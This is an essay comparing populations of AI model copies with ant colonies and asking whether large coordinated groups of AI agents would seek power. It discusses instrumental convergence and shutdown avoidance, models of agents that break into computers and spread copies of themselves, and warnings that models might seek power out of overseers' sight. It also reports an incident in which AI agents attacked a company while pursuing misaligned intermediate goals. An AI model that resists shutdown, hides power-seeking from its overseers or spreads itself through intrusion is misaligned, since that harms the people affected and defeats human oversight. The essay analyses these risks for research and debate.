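# How populations of AI model copies differ from insect colonies, and what that implies for power-seeking

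## Ant colonies, copies of an AI model, and the question about power

Companies that offer AI models run many copies of each model at once, and the copies can work together on one job. Some writers on AI risk have compared these populations to ant colonies, in which thousands of ants build, forage and fight as a group, although no single ant could do much alone. The comparison is relevant to whether large numbers of AI systems could gain power over people, and whether they would try.

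### The ant colony

An ant colony is a group of ants that live together and reproduce through one or a few members. The queen lays most or all of the eggs. The workers, all female, forage, build, tend the brood and defend the nest, and they usually leave no offspring. *The pace and shape of ant ageing* (Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler, 2025) describes the most common pattern, in which a single queen starts the colony alone, and the colony puts its resources into workers first and produces most of its new queens and males later. According to *Pest categorisation of Solenopsis invicta*, a fire ant colony has one or several queens and thousands of workers and, once mature, may produce 4,000 to 6,000 winged adults a year, which fly off to mate.

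Biologists classify ants, termites and some bees and wasps as eusocial, or "truly social". Sgolastra (2025), in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, lists the three defining traits of eusocial species: members care for the young together, only one or a few reproduce, and generations overlap, so that offspring help raise their siblings.

An ant colony's queen does not rule it. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012) write in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* that "no insect directs the behavior of another". Their work on harvester ants in New Mexico shows how a colony regulates its foraging without a ruler. These ants collect scattered seeds in the desert. A forager dries out while she searches, so the colony does best to send out many ants only when seeds are plentiful. No ant surveys the supply, but a forager almost always searches until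 she finds a seed, so foragers return faster when there is more food. In a narrow tunnel at the nest entrance, returning ants touch antennae with ants waiting to go out, and the more often this happens, the sooner the waiting ants leave.

To test this, the researchers kept returning foragers out of the nest for about three minutes, in 62 trials on 13 colonies. The flow of outgoing ants fell, and it recovered with a lag once the others could come home again. A short rule reproduces the pattern. It cuts time into equal slots, and in slot $n$ ants leave at the rate

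$$\alpha_n = \max(\alpha_{n-1} - qD_{n-1} + cA_n - d,\ \alpha_{\min}).$$

Here $A_n$ is the number of foragers that have just come back with food, and $D_{n-1}$ is the number that left in the previous slot. Each return raises the rate by $c$. Each departure lowers it by $q$, because one fewer ant is waiting at the exit. The term $d$ lets the rate decay when there is little activity, and the rate has a minimum because a few ants go out whatever happens. The number that leave is random, with mean $\alpha_n$. The fit is a weaker test than it may look, because the researchers chose the best $c$ for each trial separately and set $d$ to zero. Still, the rule does not require any ant to know how much food there is or how many of her nestmates are out.

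Most accounts call this arrangement a division of labour. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, wants biologists to drop the phrase because it suggests lifelong specialists. In about 276 of 326 ant genera the workers have similar bodies, and a worker changes her task as conditions change and as other workers take up or leave a job. Gordon sees this as an advantage because almost any ant can replace one that fails, unlike human specialists such as shoemakers and candle-makers. Some species do have workers with different body types. *Age and Task Modulate Olfactory Sensitivity in the Florida Carpenter Ant* describes small workers that do most of the chores and large ones that seem to specialise in defence. *Costs of task allocation with local feedback* agrees with Gordon that no commander assigns the tasks, but gives more weight to traits such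 as size, age and experience, which may make one worker quicker than another to respond to the same need.

Biologists call an ant colony a superorganism because its members, though they have no commander, work together so closely for the whole colony that it can be treated as one organism. The term goes back to the entomologist William Morton Wheeler (1865–1937). According to *Revising the Superorganism*, he reasoned that a colony acts as a unit, persists without merging into other colonies, develops from a beginning, and in some species reproduces as a whole. Lehtonen and Helanterä (2020), in *Superorganismal anisogamy*, compare queens and males to an animal's eggs and sperm, and workers to the rest of its body. They reserve the word "superorganism" for societies in which breeders and workers have irreversibly different bodies and depend on each other. The likeness is limited, however, because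 an ant, unlike a cell in a tissue, moves about and makes decisions on its own, as Feinerman and Korman (2017) point out in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*.

### Copies of a model

An AI language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training that determine how the model responds. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto computers and feeds in text. Each running instance is a copy. It has the same weights as every other copy of that model but its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it is working with.

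A copy that only answers questions does little in the world. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the step that changes this: developers build the model into a larger system in which a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the system carries the plan out and corrects it as results come in. A copy that uses tools in this way and takes many steps towards a task is an agent. (Tarsney himself asks for more, namely goals, beliefs about the world, and behaviour that serves the one in the light of the other. Whether a given copy has goals in that sense is open to dispute.)

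Two copies share their weights, and therefore the skills, knowledge and dispositions they acquired in training. Given identical contexts, they also assign the same probabilities to each possible next word, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Their outputs may still differ because the software usually picks among the likely words at random. The copies need not share anything else. One may be instructed to write a program and another to find faults in it. One may have a web browser and a command line, while another has no tools. Many agents save notes in memory files, but a file doesn't affect a copy that never opens it. What a copy finds out during a task stays in its own context until the copy, or the software around it, passes it on.

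Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents two ways of linking such instances in its programming tool Claude Code. With "subagents", a main agent manages all the work, and each subagent works in its own context and returns its result. In an "agent team", the members message one another and coordinate themselves, usually using a shared task list. Each member is a separate Claude instance with its own context. Even a team has a lead, which creates the team, starts the other members and coordinates their work, according to the blog post *Claude Code Swarms*. A population of copies can therefore have a commander, which an ant colony lacks, and that commander can itself be a copy.

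Whether a population of model copies is a superorganism depends on the definition. Copies don't qualify if members must be physically and irreversibly committed to one role, since new instructions can turn a programmer into a reviewer. They are even more interchangeable than Gordon's workers. If the definition instead requires members to act for the whole, sharing the same weights isn't enough, because copies of one model can work for rival firms.

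### Power-seeking and instrumental convergence

In this debate, power means control over resources and over other people's options, of a kind that is useful for many different ends. Examples include money, computing capacity, information and access to other people's systems. An agent seeks power when it acts to gain or keep such control. The worry that AI agents might do so rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so that agents with very different aims would tend to pursue the same ones. On this view, an AI agent could seek power even if nobody designed it to want power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the simplest case in a phrase that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats: "you can't fetch coffee if you're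 dead". On this argument, a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and also a reason to acquire money if it has to buy the coffee.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn the idea into a theorem. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) they define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and measure it for an agent in a given state $s$ by

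$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$R$ is a reward function, which assigns a value to every state, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards. The formula averages this over many possible reward functions and leaves out the reward of the present state, since power concerns the future. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

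States that leave more options open score higher. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down and remain in that one state for good, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever is better. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states, and in four of them the best reward is in the room. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's goals should therefore bet that it will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for a large class of such problems, and conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

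The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents from the theorem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. By the theorem's method of counting options, most reward functions then favour counting sheep. If someone objects that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, they concede that the number of options is not what matters. Thorstad adds that a trained agent acts on the values it has, and that what it would do if someone shuffled those values at random is a separate question. He seems right about this, because developers do not choose goals at random.

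Thorstad also separates two claims that Bostrom's statement conflates, that power would help an agent and that the agent will seek it. He gives the example that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In this example he has the capacity to gain power, but not the inclination, meaning the disposition to try. Someone else might be willing to rob the same bank but unable to get into the vault. A population of AI copies is dangerous in the way that people fear only if it has both capacity and inclination, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

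A model's inclination to seek power depends a good deal on its training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites an experiment in which language models played a game, and those trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that penalising visible power-seeking could teach a model to seek power discreetly or where no one is watching.

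An agent's capacity to gain power can also affect its inclination to seek it. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence than Thorstad, models an agent that always picks the option to which it assigns the highest expected value, and asks what someone who doesn't know its goals can predict about it. He finds some truth in the claim that such an agent will pursue power, but the observer often can't tell which of two options gives it more power, because that depends on what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If many copies acting together had such a chance and a single copy did not, their number could affect what they try to do as well as what they can do. This assumes that the copies act as one agent, which sharing the same weights does not guarantee.

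### Where colonies and copies differ

The comparison with insects is older than today's language models. In a January 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) likened groups of copied software to social insects and to the cells of a body. According to *Superorganism*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012), members of the web forum LessWrong came to use the word "superorganism" mostly for collections of uploads, which are human minds run as software after a brain scan. Nobody has made an upload, but copies of language models exist in great numbers, and they differ from ants in at least five ways that affect the argument.

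The most obvious difference is in what a single member can do. A harvester ant responds to the rate of contacts in a tunnel, but one copy can write a program or plan a project, so each copy adds capacity even without cooperating with others. Shared interest affects the inclination to seek power more than the capacity for it. Workers help relatives that carry many of the same genes, and it is uncertain whether common weights give copies any comparable reason to help each other. Communication also differs, since ants rely largely on touch and scent while copies can exchange long written messages, which leave room for detail, error and deceit. A colony has to rear each worker from an egg, whereas an operator with the weights and enough computers can start another thousand copies at will. Finally, nestmates differ in age and experience, and usually somewhat in their genes, while copies have exactly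 the same weights. A flaw in one copy, or a disposition to seek power in certain circumstances, is therefore present in all the others.

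## Two opposite arguments drawn from ants

People can draw opposite conclusions about copies of an AI model from the same ant colony. Some see a huge, well-coordinated group that has never tried to take over anything. Others see feeble animals that became some of the most successful on Earth by working together. People currently make this comparison. After AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, "swarm" became the standard word for the agents, according to *When models identify as a swarm*, a forum post about the incident. The post also notes that some of the agents used the word for themselves, and that people associate it with collective intelligence but also with stupid or destructive behaviour.

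The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. An ant colony can have a very large number of members, and they coordinate closely.
2. Ant colonies nevertheless stay within their niche, meaning the food, space and conditions that their species lives on, and do not seek power.
3. Large numbers and close coordination therefore do not produce power-seeking by themselves.
4. A population of AI copies resembles a colony in its numbers and coordination.
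5. Such a population will therefore not seek power just because it is large and well coordinated.

The alarming argument starts from the same colonies:

1. A single ant has very little ability.
2. Organisation alone carried ants to dominance.
3. Copies of an AI model can organise themselves better than ants, and each copy is far abler than an ant.
4. A population of copies should therefore go further than ants have gone, and could come to dominate people.

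### Whether colonies stay within their niche

Many ant colonies are large and well coordinated, but the claim that they stay within their niche is harder to support. Biologists infer a species' niche largely from where it lives and what it eats, so the claim is nearly true by definition. Some species also spread aggressively when people carry them to new places. Argentine ants now hold territory on several continents, in colonies so large that biologists call them supercolonies.

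The main limits on ants seem to come from outside the colony. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities*, a field study, compared forests from Florida to Connecticut. At the Florida site, ants were nearly ten times as numerous as other invertebrates and had more than ten times their biomass, while the cooler sites had far fewer ants. Connecticut presumably has fewer ants because its winters are colder, not because its ants show more restraint.

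The reassuring argument therefore can't assume that ant colonies show restraint. It requires only the weaker claim that they don't seek power in the sense that matters for AI, which seems true. If so, numbers and coordination aren't enough by themselves to produce power-seeking, since colonies have both and don't seek power in this sense.

That is a small result, since few people who worry about AI hold the view it refutes. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with goals, which ants may not be. Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants* describes individual ants as acting without any sense of a common goal. An animal that cannot think about next year cannot see that more control over others would help it then. The absence of power-seeking in ants therefore tells us little about what a large group of agents that can plan ahead might do.

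### Ecological dominance and power

Ants are successful by any ordinary biological measure. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, more than two million for every person. They took ant densities from 489 published studies and extrapolated them to whole types of forest, grassland and scrub. The ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as humanity. The total could be off by a quarter in either direction even by their own estimate, and it is probably too low because they had to leave out ants that live underground.

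Biologists would call this ecological dominance, meaning a large share of an ecosystem's biomass or the displacement of competing species. A species can be highly dominant in this sense and have no power, because abundance need not bring control that is useful for many different ends. According to *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), mites and springtails make up about 95% of the world's soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and their relatives. Mites and springtails have no queens or workers, and nobody thinks they control anything, although they are hundreds of times as numerous as ants.

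Ants may seem different because they do things that look like economic activity. Grace (2023), on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, lists examples. Leafcutter ants cut up leaves to feed a fungus, which they grow in the nest and eat. Other ants protect aphids from predators, move them to new feeding places and drink the sugary liquid they produce. Lemon ants kill every plant in an area except one kind of tree, creating patches known as "devil's gardens". Aphids herded by ants have fewer options than they otherwise would, so the ants have something like power over them on a small scale.

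However, each of these arrangements serves a narrow purpose. A leafcutter colony can't exchange its fungus for a herd of aphids, whereas a company can turn money into computers, lawyers or advertising. Farming also evolved without any colony working out that it would be a good idea. Natural selection favoured the ants whose behaviour happened to suit the fungus slightly better, and some ants took 30 million years to domesticate their fungus, according to a Wikipedia passage that Grace quotes. Instrumental convergence predicts that AI agents will acquire things because they could be useful for purposes the agents have not yet settled on. An ant colony may store food, but it does not acquire things for that reason.

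Ants also have little control over what people do. They sting us and eat our crops, and we work to kill them, but a colony cannot use this harm to make anyone do what it wants. Humans win most conflicts over land, and people who want to build on a nest usually can. Schultheiss and colleagues found that ground traps caught the fewest ants in urban green spaces, about a sixth as many as in savannas, though cities and savannas differ in many ways besides human influence.

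Humans outcompete ants, even though ants have had numbers and organisation for a very long time. This counts against the idea that numbers and organisation are enough for dominance over people. But it offers little comfort about AI, because we prevail over ants, despite being far fewer, by planning, using tools for many purposes and passing on what we learn, and copies of a model can do at least some of this.

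### Organisation, ability and going further

*Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) gives three reasons for ants' success: their social life, their ability to form partnerships with many other species, and the ease with which their bodies and diets evolve. Only the first is organisation, so organisation alone doesn't explain their success. Some partnerships also depend on it, though, since a solitary insect could hardly tend a herd of aphids.

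More direct evidence comes from *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025), which used X-ray scans of 880 ants from 507 species to measure how much each species invests in its cuticle, the hard outer layer of the body. Species with large colonies had generally reduced their workers' cuticle rather than their size. The groups of ants that did this also split into new species faster, whereas colony size did not correlate with the rate of splitting. Biologists often treat this rate as a sign of evolutionary success, according to *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power*, an article from OIST, the Okinawa institute where some of the researchers work. By this measure, having less cuticle seems to have mattered more than living in large colonies.

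Organisation was still one important cause of ants' success among several. Matte and colleagues propose that workers could do with less armour because the colony as a whole defended the nest and controlled disease. If they are right, organisation let colonies use fewer resources on each worker and so grow larger.

The next step is that better organised and abler members should go further. There is some theoretical support for this. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, imagine a population of $N$ AI agents that try to break into computers and run more agents there. During each attempt, which takes a time $\tau$, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its agents, for example because defenders shut them down. A successful attempt adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. If the agents work together and succeed with probability $p(N)$, the population changes at the rate

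$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu\right].$$

When agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. The term in brackets is therefore independent of $N$, and the population either grows from any starting size or shrinks from any starting size. When agents collaborate, $p(N)$ can rise with $N$, so a large population may grow where a small one would die out, even though no individual agent is more capable. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy theory, not a source of precise predictions. It shows how organisation could give larger populations of copies more capacity, as it does for ants. It does not explain where the inclination comes from, because the agents in the model try to spread from the start.

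More capable members can also make a group do worse. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of AI agents that shared a limited resource. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting individual agents learn from rewards both increased dangerous overloads, although the risk was lower when the agents formed tribes. Sophistication helped or hurt depending on the ratio of available capacity to the number of agents. The result applies only partly to copies, because Johnson had in mind deployments of roughly 3 to 15 agents, and copies of one model lack the diversity that contributed to the overloads. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a group's performance rises with the ability of its members.

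The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) is sceptical of a similar argument that starts from people rather than ants. Humans together solve problems that no individual could, the argument goes, so interacting AI agents should become collectively superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than we are. The post calls this argument hollow, even on the generous assumption that human, artificial and collective intelligence can meaningfully be compared.

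Even if copies do go further than ants, the argument still needs a reason why this would give them power over people. Ants became abundant, so going further would mean becoming more abundant. Copies of AI models are already abundant because people want their services, much as cattle are abundant because people want beef. The argument reaches its alarming conclusion only by changing the meaning of "dominance" from a large share of the biomass, for ants, to control over people, for copies.

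The alarming argument also doesn't explain why AI copies would be inclined to seek power. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* discusses an essay in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He asks us to imagine something with human-like skills and a population comparable to ours that is "seeking to disempower humanity". Anyone should be worried about that, but the inclination to seek power is an assumption of the scenario, and nothing about ants supports it.

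### How a difference affects an argument from analogy

It is tempting to think that every difference between ants and copies makes ants less useful as evidence. This is wrong, and philosophers who study analogy have worked out why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Maynard Keynes gave the name "positive analogy" to the known similarities between two things and "negative analogy" to the known differences. He called a feature "neutral" if we know that one thing has it but do not know whether the other does. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such comparisons in two columns. For ants and copies, part of the table might look like this:

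| Ant colonies | Copies of an AI model | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Many members | Many copies | Positive |
| Members work together | Copies can work together | Positive |
| Each member has little ability | Each copy has considerable ability | Negative |
| Natural selection shaped their behaviour | Training shaped their behaviour | Negative |
| They do not seek power | Unknown | Neutral |

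We cannot settle the last row by counting the others. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared logical rules have no bearing on whether things gather in groups.

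Hesse thinks a good scientific analogy needs a causal connection between the entries in the first column, and the features essential to that connection must not turn out to be missing from the second. For example, physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, but in her view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks her conditions are too strict, because analogies also work in mathematics, where there are no causal connections. In his account, the person making the argument must first state a clear link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature the conclusion is about. There must then be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

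The reassuring argument does badly by this standard. Colonies are large and coordinated and don't seek power, but there is no reason to think that their size and coordination are what prevent it. A more likely reason is that ants can't plan, a limitation that copies don't share. The alarming argument does better, at least on capacity. A harvester ant colony, for example, adjusts its foraging to a food supply that no single ant has surveyed. It's reasonable to expect that copies can also achieve more together than separately. But this links organisation only to collective performance, not to power over people.

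Once the link is stated, we can see how a particular difference affects an argument. The encyclopedia mentions that scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and that this makes it more plausible that simple life exists, or once existed, on Mars. Early Mars was probably warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument for life is stronger for early Mars because cold makes life harder. In the alarming argument, the low ability of a single ant is a handicap like the cold. Ants accomplish a great deal together in spite of it, and copies don't have it, so this difference strengthens the case that a coordinated population of copies could accomplish a great deal.

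The origin of their behaviour, by contrast, weakens the reassuring argument. Natural selection favoured foraging, nest-building and defence in ants because colonies that did these things well left more descendants. A copy gets its dispositions from training, in which developers reward the outputs they want. A reader of *When models identify as a swarm* points out in a comment that such training rewards each agent for succeeding at its own task. If gaining access to more computers helps an agent succeed, training may reinforce that behaviour, although nobody intended it. Crawley and Tanaka cite the Hugging Face incident as a case in which agents pursued misaligned intermediate goals to obtain rewards. The fact that ants don't seek power is therefore weak evidence about copies. But copies won't necessarily seek power, since developers can also use training to discourage it. Nor is it safe to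 infer that copies will spread wherever they can, as some ants do, because training need not favour multiplying as natural selection does.

Other differences don't affect either the reassuring or the alarming argument. For example, ants have legs and copies don't, but neither argument depends on legs. That difference would ruin an argument that copies could dig tunnels, so whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

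### Humans in the place of the ants

In a separate comparison, a future AI far more intelligent than humans is to us as we are to ants. This comparison is about the gap in ability between two parties and how the stronger might treat the weaker, not about what many weak members can achieve by working together.

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us, others sometimes reply that we don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this reply gets the reason wrong. Ants could do a lot that we would pay for, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects away from crops. By her rough estimate, a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about five dollars' worth of food a day. We can't explain this bargain to the ants, so we don't make it. AI systems can communicate with us, so that obstacle to trade would not exist. Grace accepts that AI may eventually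 do everything we can, in which case we might have less to offer AI than ants would have to offer us if they could talk.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores what it would mean for a superintelligent AI to serve our interests by imagining humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He describes their lives in short fictional memoirs. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. In another, they have learned about infectious disease but may take only the kinds of action that ants can recognise, so they can't use an antifungal and many colonies collapse. Conitzer worries that our own concepts may be just as inadequate for telling a superintelligent AI what we want. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas we make AI. He thinks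 this doesn't matter because he is asking what such a relationship would look like, not how it could come about.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve ants and both can sound alarming. A single superintelligent system could be as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond ants, even if it had no copies, and we would learn almost nothing about it from studying colonies. A million copies could also be formidable together even if none were more intelligent than a person. Among the less extreme possibilities he considers, Conitzer describes something close to this, an AI that understands the world less well than we do in some respects but overwhelms us through its speed or scale.

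## What one ant can do and what one copy can do

A single ant has very little ability compared with a person, which is where the alarming argument starts, but a worker can do a good deal on her own. Some of what looks like a colony's intelligence is the intelligence of one ant whom the others follow. If colonies depend on what individual ants know as well as on organisation, the ability of members matters, and a population of much abler members has much more to draw on.

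### The abilities of a single worker

Insects typically have about 100,000 to 1,000,000 brain cells, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. A honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons in roughly one cubic millimetre. Ants are related to bees, and their neuron counts are probably of a similar order of magnitude. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

A small brain is enough for some demanding tasks. Feinerman and Korman describe insects as highly adept navigators that often use several methods at once, including landmarks, scents and dead reckoning (tracking distance and direction to know the way home). Ants also learn and remember where they have found food. When a colony needs a new nest, a scout assesses the size of a cavity, the size of its entrance and how much light gets in, and she seems to combine these into a single grade. Her brain closely resembles that of a solitary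 insect, because insects had brains for hundreds of millions of years before any lived in colonies.

Some ants behave differently depending on how good their information is. A desert ant that has been to a food source herself ignores the ants she meets on her return and keeps moving fast, which rouses more of them. An ant that has only learned about the food from others reacts more cautiously. Feinerman and Korman describe this as ants knowing that they know, though an ant may need only two rules, one for when she has found food and one for when she hasn't.

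Nobody has shown that a worker ant has any representation of the colony's overall goal. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) compares ants in this respect to neurons, which process information without being aware of the goal they contribute to.

### From one ant's knowledge to the colony's

Feinerman and Korman order what colonies achieve by how far it exceeds what one ant knows or can do. Alarm hardly exceeds it. An ant that senses danger releases a chemical, her neighbours react as she did, and the signal spreads, so a single ant can rouse many others without any of them checking whether she is right. Ants are a little more cautious about trails to food. The ant that finds the food lays scent on her way home, and in many species the ants that follow it add scent only if they also find the food worth having. Later ants may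 shorten the trail, but it is still largely the route that one ant worked out.

A colony choosing a nest compares the judgements of many scouts and moves when enough of them favour one site. An individual ant that prefers nest A to nest B may reverse that preference when she also sees nest C, which is worse than both. Colonies tend to avoid this mistake because they often decide before any one scout has visited several nests.

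Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 mm long, combine individual and collective abilities when they carry a large piece of food home. The carriers soon lose their bearings and pull in whatever direction the food is already moving. An ant that knows the way then takes hold and pulls towards the nest, whatever the others are doing. After about ten seconds she loses her bearings too and behaves like any other carrier until another informed ant arrives. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* concludes that this arrangement keeps the journey as short as possible, which probably helps the ants because competitors have less time to get at the food.

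When the food hits an obstacle, the group stops heading for the nest and swings from side to side along the obstacle, which helps it find a way round. None of the ants has planned this. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) shows that the swinging can be explained by a model in which no ant senses the obstacle, but not by one in which every ant knows the direction of the nest and the food follows their average effort. Nest-building is an even stronger example, because the builders produce chambers and corridors together, probably without a plan, by adding or removing material in response to what is already there.

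Even so, Feinerman and Korman think the most complex collective processes yet described in colonies are simple compared with the brain circuits that let a single ant find her way home. They suggest this is because ants move about and mostly do not recognise one another. Neighbouring neurons can adjust their connection over a long time, whereas two ants may touch antennae and never meet again. An ant also can't easily correct a garbled message by repeating it to the same listener. Colonies that rely on what individual ants can already do avoid many of these difficulties.

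This supports the alarming argument's third step, that more capable members should achieve more. When a group is organised to spread what one member knows, it spreads more if that member knows more. A worker ant may know the way to some food, while a copy of an AI model may know how to write a program that thousands of other copies can use.

However, individual ability can also hold a group back. Czaczkes's *The memories of individual ants can make the whole colony less flexible* describes ants that kept going to a poor food source they remembered, even without scent trails to it, when a better one was available. In other cases, an individual's knowledge helps the group. Feinerman explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that a group carrying a load can get through a field of rocks by moving collectively, but would get stuck in dead ends without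 ants that know the way.

### Ants and people in the same maze

A group's intelligence is usually hard to compare with that of its members because they face different problems. For example, no test could be taken by both a brain and a single neuron. But ants can carry small loads alone and large ones together, and *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* suggests that researchers could use tasks like this to build puzzles that suit both individuals and groups.

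Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, tested longhorn crazy ants and people, alone and in groups, on the same puzzle. The task was to move a T-shaped load through a rectangular space divided into three chambers connected by narrow slits. The load fits through only after a particular series of turns, and most of the obvious moves fail. According to *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), a Weizmann Institute press release, the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in a group of 26. The researchers scaled the maze to suit each species. The ants took the load for food and tried to bring it home, while the people had agreed to take part as volunteers.

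Some of the human groups could talk freely. The researchers told others not to speak or gesture, and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions. These people could communicate only by pulling on the handles of the load, much as ants do when they carry something together.

According to Giancotti's blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length, very few single ants ever solved the puzzle. About half of the small groups did, and all of the large ones eventually did. Small groups wandered more than large ones and often got stuck. With 80 ants pulling, no single ant could easily change the load's direction, so the load kept going until it hit a wall, then slid along the wall until it came to an opening. This steady motion acted as a short-term memory, although no ant remembered where the group had been heading.

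People did better than ants on average, and a single person found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did, as Feinerman told Nautilus in *The collective power of ants*. But the best ant groups did better than the worst human groups, and people gained much less from working together than ants did. By Giancotti's account, about 60% of single people solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of groups that could talk and only about 17% of groups that could not.

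The silent groups seem to have failed because they agreed too quickly. A few people started to pull, the load went where most of them were pulling, and everyone else joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people chose the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious one, even if they had thought of something better. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it. This removed the disadvantage, but these groups still did only about as well as their average member and worse than their best, according to *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a summary on the laboratory's website. They apparently couldn't tell which of them was good at the puzzle.

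One puzzle cannot show how ability and cooperation are related in general. Giancotti notes that the participants did not have paper, books, computers or a day to think it over, and people get much of their collective ability from such things. The experiment does show that ants can gain a lot from cooperating without understanding the problem, and that people who understand it may gain nothing from cooperating if they can't explain their ideas to one another. Copies could resemble either the talking or the silent groups, depending largely on how the software around them lets them communicate.

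### Simpler workers in larger colonies

Some biologists think living in a colony makes individual insects less capable. Anderson and McShea (2001), in *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, argue that workers tend to be simpler in larger, more complex colonies. A worker in a small colony may have to do a bit of everything, whereas one in a large colony can leave some tasks to others. Natural selection may then favour a body and brain suited to a narrower range of work.

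The saving could be considerable, because brains use a lot of energy. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, removed the brains of workers from 11 species and measured how much energy the brains used. The brain accounted for 38% of a resting ant's energy use in the species with the smallest workers and 6% in the species with the largest. A colony that could manage with simpler brains might be able to feed more workers.

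The same study casts some doubt on whether ants make this saving. Workers in species with larger colonies had heavier brains, but only because the workers themselves were larger. Neither brain size relative to body size nor the brain's total energy use changed with colony size. Perl and colleagues call the wider evidence equivocal. In some ants, workers from larger colonies have relatively larger brains, while in certain fungus-growing ants they have smaller ones. These findings don't refute Anderson and McShea, who considered the range of things a worker can do as well as her brain, but we can't safely assume that large colonies always have simpler members.

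*Intelligence as information processing* (Gershenson, 2021) points out that individuals can leave some of their information processing to the group and lose ability as a result. If this happens to ants, it need not happen to model copies. The developer trains the weights once, and starting another copy does not reduce the abilities of those already running. A copy that spends a week checking spelling does not become worse at chemistry, because its weights stay the same.

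Copies do use computing power, however, so an operator with a fixed number of computers may have to choose between many copies of a small model and fewer copies of a large one. A colony faces a similar trade-off between workers that take few resources to produce and workers that take many. Developers could also train future models to specialise in narrow parts of a team's work, but they don't have to make each copy less capable as the population grows.

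### What a single copy can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a single agent can complete. It estimates how long various tasks take skilled people, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

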